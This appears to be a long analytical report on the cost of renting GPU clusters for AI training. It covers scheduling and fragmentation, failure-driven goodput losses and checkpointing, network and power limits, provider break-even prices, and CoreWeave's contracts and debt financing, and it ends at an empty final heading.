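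Some fragmentation is unavoidable. Two groups of five GPUs need two eight-GPU nodes and leave three GPUs unused in each. But often the gaps result from where the scheduler placed earlier jobs. If a job ends and leaves two nodes half empty, the scheduler can move everything from one to the other and free a whole node. Most jobs need one, two, four or eight GPUs in each node, sizes that pack neatly. For such workloads, Zhou and Wu proved that their scheduler leaves at most two avoidable part-filled nodes in the cluster, as long as it can move running jobs.

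Moving jobs is harder in practice. At Alibaba, 40% of tasks are "locked" because the business depends on them. Finding the best arrangement is also slow. A solver took about five minutes for 25 nodes and two days for 100, so Alibaba uses a quicker approximate method. To empty one node, the software may first shift a job from a second node to a third, and so on along a short chain. In a replay of two months of records, this method reduced the number of part-filled nodes by 20.2%.

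Li and colleagues traced the fragmentation at Alibaba to several causes. Often, a job had taken some of a node's GPUs and left too few for the next one, or a node had free GPUs but no free CPUs to feed them. Jobs that share a single GPU, the focus of much earlier research, hardly contributed. Larger requests could use fewer of the idle GPUs. About 5% of idle GPUs were unusable for a request for one GPU and eight CPU cores, compared with 28% for a request for eight GPUs and 128 cores.

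The network adds another restriction. In Alibaba's cluster, one access switch connects 32 to 64 nodes, or about 256 to 512 GPUs. Keeping a job under a single switch raised the speed of its all-reduce exchanges by 27%, so users often insist on it. Li and colleagues counted how many additional large jobs the cluster could have accepted with and without that condition:

| GPU type | 128-GPU jobs, any switches | 128-GPU jobs, one switch each | 256-GPU jobs, any switches | 256-GPU jobs, one switch each |
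|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| NVIDIA H20 | 32 | 17 | 15 | 4 |
| "XPU-A", from another maker | 87 | 77 | 42 | 31 |

The cluster had enough free A100s for eight 128-GPU jobs, but not even one of those jobs could fit under a single switch. Free XPU-A GPUs were still in large blocks because the departments had less demand for them. Frontier runs are far larger than these jobs. A 6,000-GPU run would need at least 12 of Alibaba's switches with every GPU beneath them free, and the switches would ideally be close to one another.

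### Do AI companies want the same chips at the same time?

A new generation of chips trains models faster, and each AI company wants to use it before its rivals do. If they all start large runs when the chips arrive, their demand is correlated, and even a weak correlation removes much of the saving from pooling.

Direct evidence is hard to find. The records from Alibaba, ByteDance and Google each come from inside one company, so they can't show whether competitors' demand peaks at the same time. A proper test would need the dates and sizes of many AI developers' bookings at a large provider.

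The price of renting NVIDIA's B200 for immediate use rose by 28% between May and November 2026, a larger rise than for the older H100 and A100, according to TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, a Chinese news brief that cites the data firm Silicon Data. This may be a sign that many companies wanted new chips at once, but a shortage of supply or growth in inference could also have caused it.

In late 2026, however, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of servers. In the last week of November, the B200's rental price rose by 4.7% to $9.52 an hour while the B300's fell by 5.7% to $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Correlated demand among customers might cause swings between shortage and surplus, but suppliers building too much would also cause a surplus.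 It is plausible that demand for training is correlated, but nobody appears to have measured it.

Pooling gains little even when customers train at unrelated times, because there are so few customers for the largest runs. If ten companies each train on 6,000 GPUs for a quarter of the time, at unrelated moments, an average of 2.5 are training at once. A provider with room for six runs could serve everyone who asked more than 99% of the time, but on average only 42% of its GPUs would be in use. If all ten companies trained in the same months, the provider would need room for ten runs, and average use would fall to 25%.

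Training runs can wait in a queue, unlike visits to a website. If the ten companies accepted a queue, the provider could serve them with far fewer GPUs and keep those GPUs busier. But He et al. mention the "pressing need" to bring language models to market quickly, which suggests that few developers would accept a long wait.

### Pooling inside one company

The argument so far applies to a provider that uses its GPUs only, or almost only, for a training run. A large AI company also serves users, runs thousands of experiments and processes data in bulk, and it can pool all of that with its own training.

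Google makes room for large jobs by evicting medium-sized ones, because large jobs are slow and wasteful to restart. It rarely evicts the smallest jobs, which finish soon and are easy to place elsewhere. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* measures the result as "scheduling goodput", which counts only the time when a job has all the chips it needs at once. Scheduling goodput is above 95% for jobs of every size, and it is higher for the largest jobs than for medium ones. Evicted jobs lose any work they had not yet saved, and Google counts that loss under a separate measure.

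At Alibaba, high-priority jobs alone take up 68% of GPU capacity. Low-priority jobs, which run at a discount and are evicted when a high-priority job needs their GPUs, raise the figure to 93%. Departments can also lend out GPUs they have reserved but don't need for a few hours, in return for a rebate. These loans peak around midnight at as much as 10,000 GPU-hours, and low-priority jobs use 90% of the GPU time lent on average. Eviction takes 13 seconds on average. The scheduler evicts the jobs that would lose the least work, which it calculates by multiplying each job's number of GPUs by the time since it last saved its progress.

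The share of GPUs with a job assigned to them rose from 68% to 93%, but this doesn't measure how much of each GPU those jobs used. Online inference, the largest category of work on the cluster, typically used only 6% of a GPU's computing units.

Batch inference makes this arrangement possible. Nearly 99% of it runs at low priority, since it can stop and resume without keeping anyone waiting. By contrast, 94% of training runs at high priority, because it needs the same GPUs for a long time. Training is therefore one of the fixed loads that the flexible work fits around. (Some developers design training to tolerate interruption, but that isn't how most of it ran at Alibaba.)

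Large runs are easier to schedule on a larger fleet. A 6,000-GPU run takes 60% of a 10,000-GPU cluster but only 6% of a 100,000-GPU fleet, so the larger fleet has many more jobs that can be moved to make room for the run and fill the space afterwards. This requires enough of the fleet to be on one fast network. A single company can also decide the order of its own runs and have the next one ready when the last one ends. Competing customers of a cloud provider have no reason to arrange this among themselves.

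These savings go to whoever controls both the GPUs and the other work. A big developer that rents a cluster for years can switch it to inference as soon as a training run ends, so the provider doesn't need to find a new tenant. A small laboratory that needs 6,000 GPUs once, for three weeks, has no other work for them afterwards. The provider then has to find another customer, and bears the cost of the idle GPUs if it can't.

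## What do failures and network limits add to the price?

A customer that books 6,000 connected GPUs for three weeks pays for every hour, including the hours when a broken server has stopped the run. An hour of useful training therefore costs more than the hourly price in the contract. How much more depends on goodput, the share of a run's elapsed time that goes into training steps the developer keeps:

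price of a useful GPU-hour = hourly price ÷ goodput

If a GPU-hour costs $3, a useful hour costs about $3.13 at 96% goodput, $3.75 at 80% and $6.82 at 44%.

Goodput doesn't measure how fully the chips work during those steps. Engineers measure that with model FLOPs utilization (MFU), which is the arithmetic needed to train the model divided by the most the chips could do in the same time. GPUs that spend a third of every step waiting for gradients have a low MFU, but goodput can still be 100% because the run never stops. Usage of "goodput" varies. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024), a study of two Meta clusters, applies the word to a whole cluster and calls the figure for a single run its "effective training time ratio", which also counts time in the queue.

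### A three-week run on 6,144 GPUs

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) breaks down the time spent on a run close in size to the one in the sample bill. Reflection pretrained Beam, a language model with downloadable parameters, on 6,144 GB300 GPUs over 21.9 days. Goodput, the share of time that advanced the training, was 77.0%. At $3 per GPU-hour, the run would have cost $9.7 million, including $2.2 million for time that added nothing to the model.

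Part of the loss came from 1.7 days when Reflection used the cluster for other purposes. Excluding that time, goodput was 83.5%. In the remaining 20.2 days, the run had to recover 103 times, about once every 4.7 hours. The median recovery took 9.7 minutes, with 5.5 spent detecting the failure, shutting down the job and assigning machines, and 4.2 spent starting the training software. At 9.7 minutes each, 103 recoveries would take about 17 hours, but the run lost about 80 hours. Repeated training steps and some much longer stoppages probably account for most of the difference.

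Before the last fifth of the run, Reflection relaunched it with all its accumulated fixes, including better detection of faulty hardware and a different schedule for saving progress. Goodput rose from 73.2% to 92.3%. Much of the earlier loss was therefore avoidable, and the tenant's own software caused some of it.

Training also ran slowly after each restart, which goodput doesn't capture. The median time to get back to 90% of normal speed was 34 minutes, and in 19 cases the run crashed again before it had fully recovered. MFU was 21% at full speed but averaged 18% over all the steps the run carried out. The 77.0% goodput alone raises the effective price of a $3 GPU-hour to $3.90, and the slow restarts raise it to about $4.55.

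### How often should a run save its progress?

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's parameters and everything else the run needs to continue, such as its position in the training data. After a failure, the run loads the last checkpoint and repeats every step since then. Saving more often reduces the repeated work, but each save can delay training.

Suppose a save delays training by δ, the run saves once every T, and failures come on average once every M. A failure typically strikes halfway between two saves, so it wipes out T/2 of work. The share of time lost to saving and repeating is then roughly

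δ/T + T/(2M)

The first term shrinks as T grows and the second rises. The total is lowest when the two are equal, at

T = √(2δM)

*From Detection to Recovery* applies this formula to its 504-GPU cluster, where a save took about 18 seconds and a run ended abnormally every 56.2 hours. The best interval between saves was 45 minutes. The operators saved every 134 minutes, so they lost 2.2% of the time instead of 1.3%. In a later phase, the share of time they lost was within 0.1 percentage points of the minimum.

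Restarting took them more time than saving checkpoints. The average failure lost 0.98 hours of work, and reloading the checkpoint and data took another 33 minutes. The median downtime was 1.9 hours when software retried automatically and 3.3 hours when staff restarted the run by hand. The report gives no goodput figure, but it was probably between 91% and 94%, based on these numbers. That is higher than Beam's average, even though each recovery took far longer, because the smaller cluster failed only once every two or three days.

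The failure rate rises in proportion to the number of servers. If a save still takes 18 seconds but a failure comes every 18 minutes, the best interval between saves is 3.3 minutes, and saving and repeating lost work take up about 18% of the time, not counting restarts.

### From 32,000 GPUs to 100,000

Salpekar and colleagues report that a recurring job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs spent 95% to 97% of its time on effective training. For 100,000 GPUs, they expect a failure every 18 minutes and a 10-minute recovery each time, which would leave 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44%, for training.

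Recovery takes longer on a larger cluster partly because the GPUs have to reconnect to one another. Reconnecting took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first training step after a restart can take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds normally, because the software has to compile code and load data in advance. Finding replacement machines can take up to five minutes more, unless the operator keeps some on standby.

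The failure rate is harder to explain. The 32,000-GPU job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At the same rate, 12,500 servers with eight GPUs each would have 29 a day, or one every 50 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues don't explain why they use 18 minutes, which they call an estimate in one place and production data in another.

The figure may come from older hardware. Kokolis and colleagues measured 6.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day on the larger of Meta's two research clusters, which uses A100 GPUs. At that rate, 12,500 servers would have one failure every 17.7 minutes. This is close to the figure, but neither paper confirms the connection.

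Failure rates on other clusters have spanned the same range. The table converts each rate to servers of eight GPUs and scales it up to 100,000 GPUs. The row for Meta's Llama 3 uses figures quoted in *From Detection to Recovery*: 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs.

| Run or cluster | GPUs | Interruptions per 1,000 servers per day | Time between failures on 100,000 GPUs |
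|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, recurring job | about 32,000 | 2.3 | 50 minutes |
| Meta, smaller research cluster | about 8,000 | 2.3 | 49 minutes |
| Meta, Llama 3 | up to 16,384 | 3.8 | 30 minutes |
| Meta, larger research cluster | about 16,000 | 6.5 | 18 minutes |
| Reflection, Beam | 6,144 | 6.6 | 17 minutes |
| 504-GPU cluster | 480 in use | 7.1 | 16 minutes |

The counts aren't strictly comparable because some include software crashes or sessions that staff ended, while those for the two research clusters cover mainly hardware faults. The rate on Meta's larger research cluster also ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 within a year, as engineers dealt with a driver bug and then with faulty network links on a few servers. One failure every 18 minutes is therefore plausible for a new or troubled cluster of 100,000 GPUs, but a well-maintained one might fail much less often.

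### Restarting one group instead of the whole run

In ordinary synchronous training, one failure makes every GPU restart. Salpekar and colleagues confine the restart to part of the cluster. They tested the method on about 98,000 GPUs:

1. The GPUs form 12 groups of 8,192, spread over four buildings. Each group holds a full copy of the model and trains on its own share of the data.
2. In each step, every GPU exchanges gradients with the GPUs in the same position in the other groups.
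3. When a GPU fails, the others wait up to 60 seconds and then drop its group from the exchange. Any group with an incomplete exchange discards its gradients and repeats the step.
4. The other 11 groups continue training. Meanwhile, the affected group replaces the broken server and restarts, which takes about 10 minutes.
5. To rejoin, the group copies the latest parameters from a healthy group while the others train the next step. At the end of that step it contributes a gradient of zero and applies the same update as everyone else, so all 12 copies match again.

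The paper puts the total stoppage at three minutes per failure. In each 18-minute cycle, all the groups train for 8 minutes and 11 of the 12 train for another 7:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18 = 80%

(The formula in the paper has 11/18 instead of 11/12, but only 11/12 gives 80%.)

The full-scale test didn't quite reach this. The failure stopped training for about three minutes, and the group's return delayed it by another 100 seconds. Together they would lower the figure to about 72%. The engineers traced 90 seconds of the delay to two software problems and say they have solutions to both, but had not yet repeated the test. They checked the method's effect on the model's quality with only 256 GPUs and found no lasting harm.

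The value of the method depends on how often failures occur. This table uses the paper's recovery times and shows the price of a useful hour at $3 per GPU-hour:

| Time between failures | Every GPU restarts | One group restarts |
|---|---|---|
| 18 minutes | 44% ($6.82) | 80% ($3.75) |
| 30 minutes | 67% ($4.48) | 88% ($3.41) |
| 50 minutes | 80% ($3.75) | 93% ($3.23) |

At the failure rate of Meta's 32,000-GPU job, a full restart would achieve 80% without the new method. Hardware that reliable would therefore be worth as much as the new method is at the higher failure rate.

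These percentages leave out the steps that a full restart has to repeat. If the run saved every three minutes, a failure would lose another minute and a half of work on average, and the 44% would fall to 36%. Restarting only one group avoids most of this loss because the other groups still hold the latest parameters.

### How many spare machines does a run need?

A run that needs 750 nodes can't continue on 749 unless its software allows for that. If the provider has no spare, the whole job waits for a repair. *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, 2026), an analysis from SemiAnalysis, reports that repairs typically take hours or days. At $3 per GPU-hour, each hour of waiting costs a 6,000-GPU customer $18,000. Six spare nodes would cost about $73,000 over three weeks, so they would pay for themselves by preventing about four hours of waiting.

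Nanos and colleagues report that the best providers keep 2% to 6% of their nodes ready as replacements. The 504-GPU cluster had three spares among its 63 nodes, or 5%. Reflection set aside more, running Beam on 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack. It chose the best-performing nodes for the run and used the rest for lower-priority jobs that it could interrupt when something broke. At $3 per GPU-hour, a customer that paid for full racks and left the spare GPUs idle would pay $3.38 for each GPU-hour used in the run.

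Spares help only if the operator removes bad machines from service. On the 504-GPU cluster, operators removed nodes that had failed, slowed down or looked suspect, and three nodes accounted for more than half of these removals. Kokolis and colleagues describe a 1,024-GPU job that failed and restarted 35 times. Because it had high priority, it evicted other jobs 548 times. A large job's failures can therefore also interrupt the work of other users on a shared cluster.

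### What does the network add?

The hourly price of a connected GPU already includes its share of the network. The network can also require changes to the servers. Ardestani and colleagues wanted 100 gigabytes a second of network bandwidth for each GPU on Meta's 83,000-GPU cluster, twice as much as in NVIDIA's standard design. To connect the extra network cards, they needed one CPU per GPU instead of one for every two. They also had to spread each group of 72 GPUs over two racks.

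Providing full speed across the whole network would take even more equipment. On the network that Salpekar and colleagues describe, the links between zones and between buildings can carry only about 36% of the traffic that the GPUs could send at once. Because of that limit and the longer delays between buildings, each group of GPUs stays within one building, and only the exchange of gradients between groups crosses between buildings. In that exchange, each GPU communicates with just two neighbours, which limits congestion.

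A network that works well in a small test can slow down a large run. On the 504-GPU cluster, training speed fell from 5,500 to 4,267 tokens a second (apparently per GPU) when the developers went from 16 nodes to 60. Until they restored the speed by changing how the model was split, each token cost about 29% more, even if the run never stopped. A storage bottleneck also appeared only at about 60 nodes. At Reflection AI, replacing one routine that had slowed communication between GPUs shortened each step by 10%.

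A customer pays for the cluster while its engineers find and fix such problems. Nanos and colleagues assume that one large pretraining cluster would need a month of paid testing at a hyperscaler, partly because customers reported weeks to months of work on Amazon's network. A month of testing adds about 3% to the cost of a three-year rental but 33% to a three-month one.

### What happens when every GPU pauses at once?

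A GPU's power draw drops whenever it stops computing to communicate. In a synchronous run, all the GPUs pause at the same time, so the swings add up instead of cancelling out. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) estimates a swing of 667 watts for each H100 GPU, or 66.7 megawatts for 100,000 of them. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) states that inference doesn't produce similar patterns, so this is largely a problem for training.

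The frequency of the power swings can matter as much as their size. Power lines and generators have natural frequencies, and a load that rises and falls at one of them can build up an oscillation. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, found that most of the variation in one large job's power draw was between 0.2 and 3 cycles a second, close to some of those frequencies. In the worst case, the resulting oscillation could damage a generator's shaft. The paper compares the risk to a 2019 incident in Florida, when a faulty power plant unit set off oscillations with a driving force of about 200 megawatts. The oscillations stopped only after the unit went offline.

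*Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that the American utility Dominion, in a year of measurements, found a data-centre load cycling about once every 2.5 seconds, which at first looked like a fault in the grid. Utilities may limit how fast a customer's demand can change. Jensen and colleagues describe the risk of blackouts and damage to the grid as a major obstacle to building new data centres.

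Choukse and colleagues compare three remedies. Software can run meaningless calculations on the GPUs during pauses, the GPUs can limit how quickly their power draw changes, or batteries in the racks can absorb the swings. The software method slowed training by less than 5%. At $3 per GPU-hour, a 5% slowdown adds about 16 cents to the price of work that would otherwise take one GPU-hour. The wasted electricity costs little more than a cent per GPU-hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, since filling the pauses of a GPU that communicates for a fifth of the time takes about 0.13 kilowatt-hours each hour.

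Hardware remedies avoid the useless calculations but bring other expenses. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* reports that the smoothing equipment in some new NVIDIA racks lasts only one to two years, and that Oracle also smooths power in software. Smoothing can also slow recovery. In Meta's 98,000-GPU test, the system that prevented sudden power changes caused 45 seconds of the delay after the failure.

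### Can two providers with the same hourly price differ in cost?

Nanos and colleagues model a three-year rental of 5,184 GB300 GPUs, with one pretraining job running on 4,096 of them. All three types of provider in the model charge $4 per GPU-hour. Two of the types are "gold-tier" neoclouds, such as Nebius and Crusoe, and "silver-tier" neoclouds, such as Lambda and Together.

| | Gold-tier neocloud | Hyperscaler | Silver-tier neocloud |
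|---|---|---|---|
| Goodput loss in the model | 6.14% | 10.53% | 20.91% |
| Price of a useful GPU-hour | $4.26 | $4.47 | $5.06 |
| Total cost, relative to gold tier | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.15 |

The second row is $4 divided by the share of time that remains. The totals also include storage, support and engineers' time. Lost hours appear in the totals as an extra charge on the same three years, but a customer that needs a fixed amount of training would have to rent 26% more hours to make up for a 20.91% loss.

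For a job that restarts from a checkpoint on a spare machine, the model counts these GPU-hours for each failure:

(time to notice + half the checkpoint interval + restart time) × GPUs in the job + repair time × GPUs out of service

If a job saves its progress every hour, a failure loses 30 minutes of work on average. With a good provider that notices the failure in 15 minutes and a restart that takes 10, each of 4,096 GPUs loses 55 minutes. The total is about 3,750 GPU-hours, or $15,000 at $4 per GPU-hour. If a slower provider takes an hour to notice and the restart takes 15 minutes, the cost rises to nearly $29,000. Repairing the broken machines accounts for less than 1% of either sum. The rest is the cost of working GPUs that wait or repeat steps.

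Losses therefore depend heavily on job size. In another of the model's scenarios, the average job uses 64 GPUs on a cluster of 2,048, and every provider loses less than 1%. A provider that is good enough for small experiments may be expensive for pretraining.

The size of the gaps between providers is less certain. The model assumes that the gold-tier provider has better recovery software than the silver-tier provider, although a customer could install some of that software itself. In its other scenarios, it assumes one failure per 25,000 GPU-hours at the better providers and one per 15,000 at the silver tier. These rates equal 7.7 and 12.8 failures per 1,000 servers per day, both higher than any average rate in the earlier table of runs and clusters. With different default settings, SemiAnalysis' *Cluster TCO Calculator* gives losses of 13.5% and 28.4% for a cluster and job of the same size.

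SemiAnalysis also had a client with an interest in the result. *Calculating the Total Cost of a GPU Cluster*, published by Nebius, says that the company commissioned SemiAnalysis to model the costs of pretraining, research and inference, and that it was the cheapest provider in all three. At equal hourly prices, the paper estimates that Amazon costs 9% more than Nebius and silver-tier providers 4% to 8% more. Slow failure detection and restarts make a large run more expensive, but a customer would need a provider's own failure records to know by how much.

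## Why do providers want long commitments?

A provider buys a cluster before earning anything from it, and has to keep paying for it after a customer leaves. In 2023, Patel and Nishball calculated that even a mediocre operator borrowing at 13% could supply an H100 for $1.525 an hour, when the best deals for customers were around $2. That margin holds only if the GPU is always rented, because $1.525 is the monthly bill divided by every hour in the month.

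### What a GPU-hour costs the provider

Suppose a provider buys 6,000 connected GPUs, enough for the sample run. The numbers are round and illustrative. Each GPU costs $50,000, including its share of the servers, network and storage, so the total is $300 million. The provider borrows all of it at 10% and repays it in equal yearly instalments over four years, after which the GPUs are worth nothing. Space, staff and repairs cost 30 cents per GPU-hour. Power costs another 20 cents per GPU-hour, for 2 kilowatts at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

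| Cost | Per GPU-hour, if always rented |
|---|---|
| Purchase price | $1.43 |
| Interest | $0.37 |
| Space, staff and repairs | $0.30 |
| Power | $0.20 |
| Total | $2.30 |

Only the power bill falls much when a GPU has no tenant. If occupancy is the share of hours that someone pays for, then

break-even price = (purchase price + interest + space, staff and repairs) ÷ occupancy + power

The useful life of the GPUs matters too, because it determines how many hours share the purchase price:

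| Useful life | 100% occupancy | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $3.79 | $4.99 | $7.38 |
| 3 years | $2.80 | $3.66 | $5.39 |
| 4 years | $2.30 | $3.00 | $4.40 |
| 6 years | $1.81 | $2.35 | $3.42 |

If a provider rented out the cluster for one three-week run each quarter and found no customers for the other ten weeks, it would need to charge $9.30 an hour, assuming the cluster lasts four years. Each empty month costs the provider $9.2 million.

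CoreWeave's accounts follow the same pattern. Its revenue was $2.58 billion in the second quarter of 2026. CoreWeave's *Record Second Quarter Revenue and Revenue Backlog Highlight Unprecedented Demand* (2026) reports that, by the company's own adjusted measures, 59% of that was left before depreciation, interest and tax. Depreciation, the accounting charge that spreads the price of equipment over its life, reduced that to 5%. After interest and tax, the company made a loss equal to 22% of revenue.

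### When the tenant leaves

If a developer rents all 6,000 GPUs for a year at $2.30 per GPU-hour and then leaves, the provider still owes $235 million of its original $300 million debt. It has to wait for another large tenant or split the cluster among smaller ones.

Providers want long commitments partly because the rent they can charge for a GPU falls once newer chips can do the same training for less money. If rents for old GPUs fall by 30% a year, a provider renting one year at a time would need to charge $3.49 in the first year to break even over four, even with no idle hours, because by the fourth year it could charge only $1.20. On these assumptions, a fair price for a one-year commitment is about 50% higher than the flat $2.30 for four years.

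*Negotiating GPU compute*, Nikodem's guide for buyers, calls this a two-year cliff. Providers want to recover their capital within 24 months, before the next generation of chips takes over, and they regard later revenue as margin. In the example, recovering the capital in that time would require a price of $3.79 per GPU-hour at full occupancy. From the third year on, each GPU-hour would cost the provider only 50 cents.

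A tenant can also run out of money. A start-up is most likely to fail when investors lose interest in AI, which is also when other tenants would be scarce and rents low. The provider could therefore suffer all of these losses at once.

### What the contract moves to the customer

A take-or-pay contract requires the customer to pay for a minimum amount of capacity, even if some of it goes unused. CoreWeave's contracts of this kind typically ran for two to five years and brought in 96% of its revenue in 2024, according to CRN's *Seven Things To Know About CoreWeave’s S-1*. Lockwood writes in a profile of the company that customers rent whole clusters for four years on average and pay 15% to 25% of the contract's value in advance.

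A four-year contract on the example cluster, at $3 an hour, is worth $631 million. A 20% deposit would be $126 million, or 42% of what the GPUs cost. The deposit lets the provider borrow that much less, and the provider already holds the money if the customer later fails. The contract protects the provider against an empty cluster and falling rents, but only while it lasts. If it ends after two years, the provider must find another customer for old GPUs while about half the debt is still unpaid.

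A long commitment shifts risk from the provider to the customer. If the customer's research plans change, or a new chip halves the cost of training, it still pays the old price for the old GPUs. Nikodem lists terms that return some of this risk to the provider, such as the right to rent fewer GPUs after 18 months, switch between GPU types, or carry unused hours forward. A customer can get a discount by paying more upfront, since this saves the provider interest.

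Take-or-pay doesn't protect a provider that fails to deliver. In the contracts CoreWeave has filed, the customer has to pay only if CoreWeave supplies the capacity, according to *CoreWeave* (2026), an analysis by the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors. If the building or its power supply is late, the provider may already owe interest on GPUs that no customer has to pay for yet.

### Borrowing on the tenant's credit

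A provider can borrow against a customer's promise to pay, and the better the customer's credit, the cheaper the loan. CoreWeave uses "delayed draw term loans", which it draws in stages as it buys equipment. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals*, compared seven of the agreements. They share a basic structure:

1. A subsidiary set up for the purpose holds an individual deal, including the GPUs that the parent company sells to it.
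2. Lenders advance part of the cost of the equipment, and the parent finds the rest.
3. The customer's payments go into that deal's own account, which pays the lenders before anyone else.

Two of the older loans also require a margin of safety. If the lenders are still due $100 in principal and interest, the contracts behind the loan must be on course to bring in at least $140, or CoreWeave has to repay faster. Under one of these loans, if CoreWeave agrees to shorten a customer's contract or cut its price, it can't slow its repayments as a result unless the lenders consent.

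Loans finance between 60% and 90% of the equipment. For a $300 million cluster, the parent company would have to provide $120 million if the loan covered 60%, or $30 million if it covered 90%. Interest ranges from 2.25 to 13 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark American rate. One loan advances 90% against one class of contract, reportedly Microsoft's, and 75% against another, reportedly OpenAI's.

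In early December 2026 CoreWeave set terms on a six-year, $4.3 billion loan to buy NVIDIA equipment for a contract with Meta. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026) reports that the loan is rated investment grade although CoreWeave itself is rated junk, and that investors placed orders for more than $8 billion. *CoreWeave Lines Up a $4.5 Billion Meta-Backed Loan at 7%* (Faisal, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that a week earlier bankers had expected to pay investors 7% to 7.5%, while CoreWeave's own bonds yielded 18%.

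Meta's credit explains only part of that gap, because the lenders also have a claim on the GPUs and get the first of Meta's payments. Holders of CoreWeave's ordinary bonds have neither protection. Still, the gap is large enough to affect rents. If the provider in the example paid 7% instead of 10%, its break-even price would be $2.19. At 18% it would be $2.62, or $23 million a year more across the cluster. A provider can therefore charge Meta less than it charges a start-up for identical GPUs and make the same profit.

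### CoreWeave's customers and its debts

A provider that prefers customers with excellent credit ends up with few customers. Microsoft accounted for 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024 and one other company for 15%, according to IPO filings reported by Fortune (2025). Customers had committed to pay $15.1 billion for services CoreWeave had not yet delivered, according to its *Prospectus*.

That figure has grown ninefold since. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* puts the company's backlog, a slightly broader measure, at $66.8 billion at the end of 2025. The average contract had lengthened from four years to five, and the largest customer's share of the backlog had fallen from 85% to no more than 35%. The backlog reached $132.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

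CoreWeave's debt has grown quickly too. It stood at $35.6 billion at the end of June 2026, and the borrowings that Cape Fear Advisors tracked rose by about $12 billion over the next three months. Interest came to $846 million in the third quarter, or 23% of revenue. The principal due in 2027 rose from $6.2 billion to $11.0 billion during that quarter.

Only part of this debt is tied to a particular customer. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the company took on $25.9 billion more debt than it repaid between January and September 2026, of which only $8.0 billion was in the subsidiaries set up for individual deals. The parent company and its financing from equipment suppliers account for the other $17.9 billion. The parent also guarantees most of the deal loans, so if a customer's payments fall short, it has to cover the shortfall on the loans it guaranteed as well as pay its own debts.

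Investors' view of all this changed several times within about a year. In June 2026 the data-centre developer Applied Digital borrowed $1.59 billion at 7% for a site that CoreWeave would use, down from 10% the previous November (Stan, *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*, 2026). By mid-October, bonds that CoreWeave had issued in June at 9.675% were yielding about 15%, according to Reuters figures relayed by EconoTimes (*CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny*, 2026). The average yield for junk-rated companies was then 8.41%, an 18-month high (EconoTimes, *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise*, 2026).

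The yield on CoreWeave's existing bonds is roughly what the company would have to pay on new ones. A rise in the yield doesn't change what it pays on bonds it has already sold. In November, CoreWeave said it did not intend to issue more unsecured debt at the parent company through 2027 at such yields.

CoreWeave is relying more on advance payments from customers. Customers paid in advance on 70% of its deals in 2026, in some cases for the entire contract, and the company expected to collect about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits over the following three months. A customer that pays in advance is in effect lending to its provider, and takes on the risk that the provider might fail before delivering what the customer has paid for.

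### GPU clouds as landlords

Evan Conrad, who runs the GPU marketplace SF Compute, argues that renting out GPUs is closer to the property business than to ordinary cloud computing. He made the comparison in Latent Space's *SF Compute*, a podcast from around when CoreWeave went public. A conventional cloud company buys cheap hardware, adds software and can earn margins of 50% or more. A customer running a payroll website buys only as many processors as the site needs, so it doesn't mind paying extra for convenience.

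AI developers want as many GPUs as their fixed budgets will buy, because more GPUs always make the model somewhat better. If a provider adds 10%, or $100 million, to a billion-dollar bill for its software, the customer can save money by leaving and spending $50 million on engineers to write its own version. Providers therefore have to compete on price, much of which depends on the interest rate they pay. Conrad concludes that CoreWeave was sensible to sign long contracts with customers whom lenders trust, as a commercial landlord would.

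According to Conrad, many GPU clouds tried renting for short periods at high prices. Charging $5 for a GPU that costs $1.50 would cover the risk of later price falls, if the $5 price lasted. But competitors pushed prices down, leaving providers with short contracts at low prices. Lenders charge the highest interest rate on that combination because it is the riskiest.

The comparison with property is limited because an owner can rent out an office building for decades but has to recover the cost of a GPU in a few years. Conrad may also underrate what the provider contributes. In SemiAnalysis' pretraining model, a silver-tier provider cost 15% more than a gold-tier one at the same hourly price, a bigger gap than the 10% in his example. And he has a commercial interest, since SF Compute's business depends on separating the ownership of GPUs from the services that run on them.

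SF Compute began as a customer bound by such a contract. Conrad and his colleagues wanted to train an audio model and assumed they could rent a large cluster for a month, but every provider they asked insisted on a year or more. They signed for a year, planning to use one month and sublet the other 11. The rent was about $500,000 a month and they had about $500,000 in the bank, so one month without subtenants would have bankrupted them. They spent the first year finding subtenants and never trained the model they had planned. Conrad now thinks the providers were right to refuse, because a customer who could leave after a month would have left the providers with the same problem of filling the remaining months.

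SF Compute now leases out clusters on contracts that allow subletting. Conrad said in the podcast that customers could rent thousands of H100s for a single hour, usually because someone with a longer contract was selling back time. The price falls until somebody takes the GPUs. Customers could also cancel a long contract by paying the difference between their price and the market's. With a year left on 6,000 GPUs at $3 per GPU-hour and a market price of $2, that would cost about $53 million. Subletting can save a customer from paying for a cluster it doesn't need, but the customer still loses money if the market price has fallen.

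### When old GPUs hold their value

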